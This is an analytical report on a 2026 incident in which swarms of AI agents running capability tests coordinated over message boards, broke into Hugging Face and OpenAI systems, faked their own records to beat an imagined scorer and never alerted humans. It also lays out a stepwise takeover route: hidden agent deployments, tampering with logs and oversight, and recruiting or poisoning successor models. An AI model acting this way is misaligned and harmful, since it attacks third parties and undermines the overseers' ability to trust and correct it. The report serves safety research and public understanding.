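Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of finding a way into a certain network in a day. If 700 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^700, or about 99.9%. If that agent tells the others, all 700 have a way in. Copies of the same model gain less than this, because they tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. But they can also split up a job that is too long for any one of them, and pass on their notes when they stop.

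A group can accept losses that a lone agent would avoid. A hypothetical agent with a 5% chance of passing its own test could run an experiment that would end its run but raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. On average, the experiment loses 0.05 passes and gains two. An agent that cares only about its own result would refuse, but it would accept if it valued another agent's pass more than a fortieth as much as its own.

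Agents could do all of this without wanting lasting power. They may cooperate only until they finish a task, and then have no use for each other or for anything they took. Agents that wanted lasting power would have reason to keep their access after the task, keep each other running, hide from people who could stop them and bring later models into the group. During the task, the two kinds of agents can look much the same, because controlling a server helps with both finishing the task and gaining lasting power.

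### A test with impossible tasks

Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August, one of them by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), for which OpenAI gave access to two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They reconstructed events from the agents' messages and from transcripts, which record each agent's written reasoning and actions.

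The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran the agents in separate environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. It is hard to know in advance whether a flaw is serious enough to exploit. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way, and OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved.

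About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI never planned to release this model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

OpenAI had already received several warnings. In May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents for it, and others began leaving notes of their own. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using a shared software service as a message board, but saw no need to stop the test. A week later the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed, and OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator control of it. The company repaired the service and started again with a fresh copy, which wiped the messages. When testing resumed on 7 July, the leaders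 responsible for incident response still did not realise how much the agents had been communicating.

### From a request for help to an attack

On 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the new board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

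Within an hour of the first message, one agent had suggested a way to work out the flag for any task without doing the task. Another later confirmed that it worked. Every agent on the board could then have passed, but the agents had concluded from the research paper on ExploitGym that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had not implemented that check, but the agents spent the following days trying to defeat it.

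The attack on Hugging Face began as a minor part of this effort. Some agents thought the company might hold records of other AI systems taking similar tests, which could show how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login credentials that their owners had left exposed online, and shared them with the group.

Early the next morning, the same agent extracted confidential data from one of Hugging Face's servers. Other agents did the same, and hundreds stopped their other work. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in. By the afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's live systems, and within another 13 hours they had administrator-level control in several parts of its network.

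According to OpenAI, the agents eventually ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging system.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all of the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

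Meanwhile, agents were still active inside OpenAI. On 19 July they took control of part of its research infrastructure, which finally set off an alert. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and regained administrator access using stolen keys that earlier agents had left behind. On 20 July, OpenAI staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and linked the agents to the attack, nine days after the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

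### Coordinators and volunteers

On 9 July, a new agent joined the board with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent reasoned that it should delegate work rather than "own everything", and began assigning other agents to projects meant to replace impossible tasks with possible ones, to learn about the scorer or tamper with it, and to falsify the agents' own records.

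It became the most prominent coordinator but never commanded the whole group. While it was active, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Other agents started their own projects, and different coordinators led the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. A resource could have an owner, and any agent could veto a plan or ask others to hold off. In one case, a file that a team needed had disappeared and its owner wasn't answering. A teammate announced a countdown and replaced the file only when no one objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. The rules worked less well in another case, when an agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and then went ahead.

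Much of the research depended on agents that were willing to risk failing their own tasks. Some experiments could help only other agents, because the agent running them would stop before the results came in. Coordinators therefore had recruiters look for agents whose computing budgets had nearly run out. One volunteer tried to force its environment to restart. The other agents never heard from it again, and they warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

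Recruiters pressured one reluctant agent by telling it that its experiment "saves hundreds", and it apparently gave in. Another agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget, but agreed after concluding that its own prospects were "already near zero".

These agents were giving up less than it might seem. Any agent that had seen its flag through the shortcut believed the scorer would fail it anyway, so it thought it had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment backed out when its own turn came. It estimated that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of harming its task. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra says that agents accepted a loss when it would bring the others a large benefit, but not when the benefit was small. Agents would behave this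 way if they gave some weight to each other's success but more to their own.

Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved several things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. But by 13 July the agents had still not achieved their main aim of finding a general way past the scorer they imagined. By sharing information, they had also spread their mistake about the scorer as efficiently as their discoveries. This episode closely fits Taylor's prediction that AI systems will hack well and judge badly.

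### What the agents were after

The investigators had AI systems examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Most of these agents gave several reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
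| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out work another agent had assigned | 25 |
| Restart the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents or the group | 21 |

For about 60% of them, the main motive was to get information about the scorer, and for about 30% it was to get solutions or records. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The investigators' version explains more, because the agents already knew how to produce the flags and would have had little reason to steal answers. In both versions, the agents were trying to get a passing score.

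### What they knew about the rules

Each agent had instructions to use only the specified flaw. The investigators checked between 10 and 30 transcripts on this point. Agents often wrote that they or others were breaking the rules, and the investigators found none that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the test. One agent noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds but continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it."

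Ethical concerns occasionally changed what the agents did. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. A third agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and first asked the group for permission. One of the agents attacking Hugging Face vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the third agent complied.

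Agents sometimes treated the group as an authority that could overrule the user. In an AI-assisted essay on the dispute, Rao describes an agent from OpenAI's account that had recognised the attack as unauthorised. When another agent posted "GO" with a deadline, the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead.

No agent alerted a person. Across about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, or that they had nobody to tell, although by then the group had internet access and could have sent an email.

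If 1,200 agents had each had an independent 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none of them would do so was about six in a million. Either each agent's chance was far below 1%, or their choices were closely linked. Both are plausible for copies of one model. A secret shared by 1,200 people would probably leak because people differ, but if one copy decides to keep quiet, the others are likely to decide the same. This is a serious problem for any safety plan that relies on some copies reporting the others.

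The agents made little effort to deceive people, though they did try to deceive the scorer. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent ran small tests in which it made its record show something other than what it had done. The clearest attempts to mislead humans were much cruder, such as giving malicious changes at Hugging Face harmless-sounding descriptions.

### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, spread over three visits. OpenAI paid them nothing, though it gave them free use of its models. It also set the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July, before the takeover of its own infrastructure. The company could remove confidential details from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They could not run the main model themselves because OpenAI had shut it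 down.

The transcripts they had on their first two visits covered only about 30% of the activity. OpenAI supplied more for the third visit, which brought the total to about 1,300 and the coverage to a little over 90%. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the large projects and the extent of the sacrifices became clear only then. If they had stopped after two visits, or if OpenAI had shared less, they could easily have missed most of what happened.

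Many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote more than a thousand pages. They checked what they could, but they took some time to notice some of the errors. The model also tended to take the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, which may have made the group look better organised or better intentioned than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

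Hugging Face and OpenAI independently found evidence of the break-in, and the messages can be counted and read. The figures for motives are less certain because an AI system sorted the reasons and nobody had time to check its work carefully.

### Seeking power or cheating on a test

OpenAI sees the incident mainly as reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. Its review of the training supports this. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but instead broke into where the program was stored and copied it, and training rewarded the result. Attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure became more common over one of the main model's training runs, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication also increased.

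The test results fit the same explanation. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason longer were also more likely to join. The model had learned not to give up and had sometimes gained from getting around obstacles, and it was now facing tasks with no legitimate solution.

Several critics blame the people who ran the test. Rao reports that Heidy Khlaaf, a security engineer, thinks words like "rogue" obscure poor isolation and weak monitoring. Ann Dooms, a mathematician at the Brussels university VUB, argues that describing the agents as if they were people shields OpenAI's technical blunders from scrutiny. These critics have a strong case, because OpenAI missed warnings in June and July.

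In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes agents as simple programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and then carry it out. He thinks companies should stop running such systems unsupervised. He first explained the swarm as a few programs delegating parts of their work, but on 1 September he added a correction acknowledging that OpenAI had run many hundreds of separate programs.

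Newport also thinks that the agents' written reasoning is unreliable and partly borrowed from science fiction. That is a good reason not to read much into an agent's excited capital letters, but it doesn't account for what the agents did. They spent days trying to get around a check that they had inferred from a research paper and that didn't exist. It is hard to make sense of that work unless their written belief in the check helped to cause it.

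*The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, by ndurner, quotes a commentator called prinz, who calls the models "means-misaligned" but not "ends-misaligned", meaning that they used forbidden methods to pursue the goal OpenAI had given them. It also cites the researcher Herbie Bradley, who argues that a case of reward hacking does not imply instrumental convergence.

Bradley's argument holds up better for survival than for resources. Agents volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, and neither report describes an agent copying its weights or resisting shutdown to survive. But the agents collected internet access, credentials and administrator rights, often without a specific plan for using them. Two thirds of the sampled agents mentioned infrastructure or credentials as a reason to join the attack, and some wrote about building general abilities for the group. This is close to what Omohundro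 and Bostrom predicted, even though the final goal was only a test score. It also meets Carlsmith's definition of power-seeking, whatever the agents wanted the power for.

There is much less evidence that the agents were acting together to gain lasting power. They were trying to pass their tests, and they paid little attention to the people who could stop them. On 19 July, after gaining control at OpenAI, they were so conspicuous that the company noticed within hours. Cotra doubts that this indifference to people is a stable trait. She thinks that if the agents had been told that humans would check their work, they would probably have put the same effort into fooling humans.

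Some of the power also outlasted the agents that gained it. On 19 July, agents used keys that earlier agents had stolen, and there is no sign that the earlier agents planned this. Access can build up from one group of agents to the next even if each agent is only trying to pass a test.

Cotra's own reading is among the most alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover that would begin inside an AI company. This is a personal impression of both the agents' motives and their abilities. In Gizmodo's *How groupthink, altruism and peer pressure led OpenAI models*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who was not one of the investigators, says he was also surprised by how altruistic the agents were toward each other.

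Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists some mitigating factors, including that a hacking test suggests hacking and that OpenAI had turned off some safeguards. When OpenAI later gave models the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products, their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. This is reassuring for customers, but companies run their newest models internally first, often without those protections.

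The hacking theme may matter less. Cotra says the investigators found no particular evidence that it caused the behaviour, and she points to a biology task with a missing file, where an agent also went beyond what it was allowed to do. She thinks the impossible tasks are a better explanation. Giving the same model impossible tasks of other kinds would settle the question, but nobody has run that experiment.

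Rao proposes another useful experiment, in which researchers would fix the security mistakes, give a large group of agents a safe place to exchange messages, set them separate tasks and see whether the group organises itself again. "If it does," Rao writes, "bad security explained the escape but not the swarm." There is already some evidence that it would. After OpenAI wiped the first message board in early July, agents created new ones within days. But the company had trained the main model in environments where such boards were available and sometimes useful, so a model with different training might not do the same.

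## Gaining control of an AI company and of the next models

An AI system that stayed inside its developer would already be running on some of the best computers in the world, whereas one that escaped would have to find chips, pay for them and keep their owners from noticing. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the newest models are in "the best possible spot in the world for grabbing power".

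A leading AI company has huge data centres, the weights of the strongest models and the process that produces the next models. Control of that process is probably the most valuable of these, because it allows someone to influence the goals of future models, which will work for businesses, governments and armies. Thieves who steal 10,000 GPUs, by comparison, can run only the models they already have. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to own most of the world's computing power from 2028.

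### From hidden agents to control of the company

The route to takeover that Cotra describes begins with a rogue deployment, a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. OpenAI's staff started the agents that were involved in the July attack, and each had a task and a limited computing budget. In a rogue deployment, however, agents would start other agents, which could work on the group's projects without those limits.

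Cotra imagines 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 of these agents using a small part of the company's computing power. If the computers that trained a model can run 76,000 copies of it, as estimated earlier, 1,000 agents would use about 1.3% of that capacity, which the company might mistake for ordinary waste. Ten thousand would use about 13%, and a research team would probably want that capacity for its own work.

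This step requires agents to have an employee's permissions to launch jobs and a reason to want helpers. Cotra thinks the July agents had the reason but lacked the permissions during the week she studied. Either strict limits on who can start agents or accurate records of what every chip is doing would block this step.

The agents may have come close. According to Hugging Face's technical report, which Patel quotes, the agents built a "self-respawning fleet" on 11 of the company's machines, and it had to wipe and rebuild a core cluster. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* also quotes Patel's view that the public evidence does not rule out a lasting deployment inside OpenAI, though he doubts there was one. Agents later gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

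The hidden agents would then have to compromise the company's oversight. They might watch staff messages for signs of suspicion, alter logs, or interfere with the AI systems that investigators use. Cotra says that if GPT-5.6 Sol had left the worst findings out of its analysis of the July attack, people might have blamed ordinary sloppiness, because these models make strange mistakes.

This step requires agents to think ahead about people. The July agents hardly did, though Cotra doubts that later ones will be so indifferent. An incident in May gives her view some support. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an old German-language wiki as a message board and made some edits while posing as its administrator, for unknown reasons.

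Staying hidden also gets harder as the group grows. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of making a mistake that exposes everyone. A group of 100 would have a 74% chance of staying hidden for 30 days, but a group of 1,000 would have only a 5% chance. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the chance could be much higher if the model is careful, or much lower if it is careless.

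Next, the group would recruit newer models, which companies train every few weeks. The hidden agents could invite each new model to join, or they could tamper with its training data to make it loyal. In July, agents running on a different model found the earlier agents' message board and finished one of their projects, which was to replace impossible test tasks with possible ones.

But both sets of agents wanted to pass tests, whereas a newer model with other goals might ignore the invitation or report it. Hidden agents that tried to shape its goals would have their own alignment problem, which they would have to solve in secret on a model more capable than themselves. This looks like one of the weaker steps in the argument, at least until AI systems understand training much better than they do now.

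Cotra expects staff to make the fourth step easier by delegating more and more of the company's work to AI. She says signs of a hidden group could get lost beneath "the ocean of people voluntarily handing off stuff to AI agents". For delegation to go far enough, AI systems must become good at the work and managers must value speed more than checking. The chain would break if people kept making the important decisions, such as what to train and who gets access, and could reliably check whether those decisions were carried out.

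In the last step, the group gains effective control of the company. Staff might keep their jobs and shareholders might keep their shares, while compromised systems ran operations, wrote the reports that managers read and built the next models. Data centres would still need electricity, buildings and repairs, so a board or government that discovered the problem could shut them down. The group would keep control only if nobody found out, or if people depended on the systems too much to switch them off. Cotra thinks governments and armies might depend on the systems by then, which could let the group seize physical power too.

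She doesn't give a probability for each step. If each of the five steps had a 50% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the whole chain would have about a 3% chance. At 80% each, it would have about a 33% chance. The later steps may well be more likely to succeed than the first, since agents that had already compromised the company's security would find most things easier.

### METR's assessment of four companies

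Before the July attack, METR had examined the first step, asking whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the four companies gave its researchers access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how they used AI, how they monitored it and how fast it was improving.

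METR tested AI agents' capabilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, which matter a great deal for staying hidden.

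To judge agents' motives, METR relied mainly on real incidents and on cheating in its own tests, and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The July attack fits this description well, though on a far larger scale.

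METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, agents at all four companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments.

The companies had considerable influence over what the public could read. Each could remove private details, and any of them could have silently withdrawn before approving the release of its information. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not important to its main assessment. But it stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report.

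Those conclusions are about models from nine months ago, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. On 5 December, METR's home page listed several newer studies but no second Frontier Risk Report.

### How far the July attack got

When Cotra judged that the July attack was more than halfway to takeover, she meant takeover through an AI company. She thinks another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could make agents try very hard to keep a hidden deployment running.

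Some readers took this as a forecast of takeover within months, so Cotra added an explanation to her post on 30 August. She expects that agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting deployment inside an AI company within six months, by about the end of February 2027. She thinks a takeover could plausibly follow but did not predict one by that date.

Even with this clarification, "half way" is hard to interpret. The attack is strong evidence about whether agents will cooperate and break rules, but much weaker evidence about the last two steps, which depend on how much authority people hand over. Agents can't make an army depend on them by hacking a research cluster, for example. Cotra had already studied this danger closely when she and Wijk led METR's work on the Frontier Risk Report, yet she was still surprised and alarmed in August.

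Patel accepts the basic story but expects it to unfold more slowly. He thinks AI may not fully take over AI research until the 2030s and that superintelligence is perhaps five to ten years away. Cotra agrees that more time would give people more chances to notice a hidden group, but she points out that the group could wait and recruit each new model as it arrived.

Moody objects to the word "rogue" because he thinks it misleadingly treats software like a person. METR's definition avoids most of this problem because it depends on whether people know about an agent and have permitted it to run, which are matters of fact. In *Import AI 471*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worries most about the agents coordinating, which he thinks AI systems do better and much faster than people.

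### How much AI research AI can do

Cotra's third and fourth steps depend on AI systems taking over the work of building AI. If AI systems do take over that work, each model can help build a better one, which can then help even more with the next. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement.

AI companies report that AI already does much of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they could produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI.

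Self-reports like these are weak evidence. Anthropic itself expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called for basic details, such as the question's wording and how long people spent answering it. METR pointed out similar problems with a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

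Anthropic also describes an experiment in which Claude agents themselves researched how to get a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored each attempt by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

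Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, which is consistent with the weak strategic judgement METR found in the AI systems of all four companies. To track one part of this skill, Anthropic took 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong approach, and asked various models what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. The comparison is biased in the models' favour, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been better.

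Agents can do much of the labour of research, but people are still better at deciding which problems matter and which results to trust. Anthropic argues that agents' weakness here may not slow progress much, since most advances come from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. That is plausible, so the best evidence is how fast models are actually improving.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

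METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure this. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

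The public can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The company had also disclosed less in public than in private. In its public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

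Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress is a bigger change than it sounds. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If each contributed half of the earlier progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

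Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so progress in methods grows with the square root of labour. Tripling that progress would then require nine times the labour. The table applies this reasoning to several of METR's figures, assuming that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace of better methods | Speed-up of researchers' work |
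|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (other developers' models included) | 1.8 times | 3 times |
| 1.5 times (low end of METR's interval) | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1.9 times (METR's main estimate) | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 2.8 times (high end of METR's interval) | 4.6 times | 21 times |

Cotra's own best guess is about 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up, but the earlier surveys are a reason not to rely on that figure.

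She considers what would happen if the acceleration compounded, with better models speeding up the research that produces still better models. A naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, AI's contribution has to grow faster than the remaining problems get harder. In her simple model, computing power for experiments also limits progress, so a hundredfold increase in labour makes methods improve only ten times faster. If some experiments take a long time to run, extra labour will help even less.

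*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so outsiders have to rely on METR's conclusion about the question that matters most for the extrapolation.

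Faster research could also widen the leading company's advantage. Suppose it is three months ahead of a rival when its pace doubles. If the rival gets the same boost on reaching that level, it stays three months behind, but that lag now represents twice as much progress. If the rival never gets the boost, the gap after a year equals 15 months of progress at the old pace. A hidden group inside the leading company would benefit either way, because the models it could recruit would be further ahead of those defending everyone else.

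### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, follows this feedback loop month by month. A fictional company called OpenBrain automates its research during 2027, and by September its model Agent-4 is finding better methods about 50 times faster than people could alone. Agent-4 is misaligned and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. When evidence of this comes out, the story splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain carries on and humanity loses control. In the other, the company slows down and replaces Agent-4 with models that people can understand better.

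Agent-4 is already OpenBrain's official research workforce, so it doesn't need a rogue deployment. The scenario therefore skips the first step of Cotra's route, and strict limits on who can start agents would not have prevented it. Agent-4 still has to deceive the people checking its work and shape the goals of a more capable successor.

*AI 2027* presents its scenario as one concrete possibility, and the team behind it has since changed its forecasts. In December 2025 the team released a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding a few years later, mainly because it now expected less help from AI before that point. METR's estimate for Anthropic is directly relevant to that expectation. Mowshowitz thinks the measured pace is several months ahead of the original scenario, and Cotra says that a naive extrapolation gives an earlier date for superintelligence than the *AI 2027*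 team has projected. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. Running a company's research, as Agent-4 does in the scenario, also takes judgement about which problems to work on.

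## Getting people to help: persuasion, payment and threats

An AI system on somebody else's computers can send messages, write software and move money, but it can't replace a failed power supply or stop a technician from pulling a plug. A person also has to sign the lease on a building, walk past its guards, and give soldiers orders they will accept. Until robots can do most physical work, a system seeking lasting power would need people to do these things.

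People might help an AI system for money, out of conviction, out of fear, or because they don't know whom they are helping. How hard it is to get their help depends mostly on what the system asks for. It is much easier to find a stranger who will deliver a parcel than an official who will commit a crime.

### Paying people

AI agents can already hire people for lawful errands. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets agents post jobs and pay the people who do them. Semafor reports that the site has more than 11,000 job adverts, and that an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

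Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 jobs publicly listed on the site one day that February. Ninety-nine were posted through channels meant for software, but people can use those channels too, so the data can't show how many jobs AI agents posted on their own initiative. The median pay was $25 per worker, and the 303 jobs attracted 50,953 applications. Few of the jobs seem to have been done. Only 37 were labelled "completed", and the site had no record of anyone filling 35 of those. Applicants also couldn't tell whether a person or an AI was hiring, because the site labelled nearly every poster as human, including those behind all 99 jobs posted through the software channels.

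Agents have managed staff as well. Andon Labs, a safety start-up, lets AI agents run small businesses. When its café needed a barista, the agent in charge advertised the job, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). Luna, the agent that runs the company's San Francisco shop, hired two full-time workers and later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the attendance policy itself but forgot about it until somebody told it to look, as reported in The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

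Andon Labs is the workers' formal employer and guarantees their pay. An agent acting alone could not offer that, because no legal system recognises it as a person, as JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out. RentAHuman partly solves the problem for small jobs by holding the money until the worker finishes. But if a system promised a reward that it could pay only after gaining power, its helper would have only its word to rely on.

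An AI system's lack of legal status matters less for crimes, since no court would enforce a human criminal's promise either. The price is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a possible accomplice thinks getting caught would be as bad as losing $1 million and has a 20% chance of happening. The crime is then worth the risk only if the reward is above $250,000. If the accomplice also thinks the system has only a one in four chance of paying, the reward has to exceed $1 million. A rogue system earning a programmer's salary could hardly afford that, though it could hire many couriers.

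Asking people for help is also risky because they may report the request. Suppose that 1% of the people a system approaches would agree, 5% would go to the police and the rest would ignore the request. The system would have a one in six chance of finding an accomplice before somebody reported it. If the plan needed three accomplices, the chance of finding them all before a report would be about 0.5%. A report might not expose the system, since it could have posed as a person, but it would warn whoever was guarding the target.

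A system could avoid much of this by asking only for errands that look innocent, so that nobody involved knows the plan. This works only for plans that it can divide into such errands. The hardest steps usually need someone with special access, who has more reason than a courier to ask what a request is for.

### What persuasion experiments have found

Persuading people costs much less than paying them, and AI systems are now very good at it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The models moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive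 conversation.

The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, 36–42% of the original effect remained.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In the most persuasive conditions, they made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30% of those claims were inaccurate. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point to the persuasive effect, and training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. These results are evidence against the idea that a superintelligence could find the perfect words for each listener, but they cover only political opinions and models from 2025 or earlier.

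*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer and older AI models with skilled human persuaders. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic.

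| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinions | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

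The models won by writing more, and faster. They produced 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' speed and length, the models did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had made things up.

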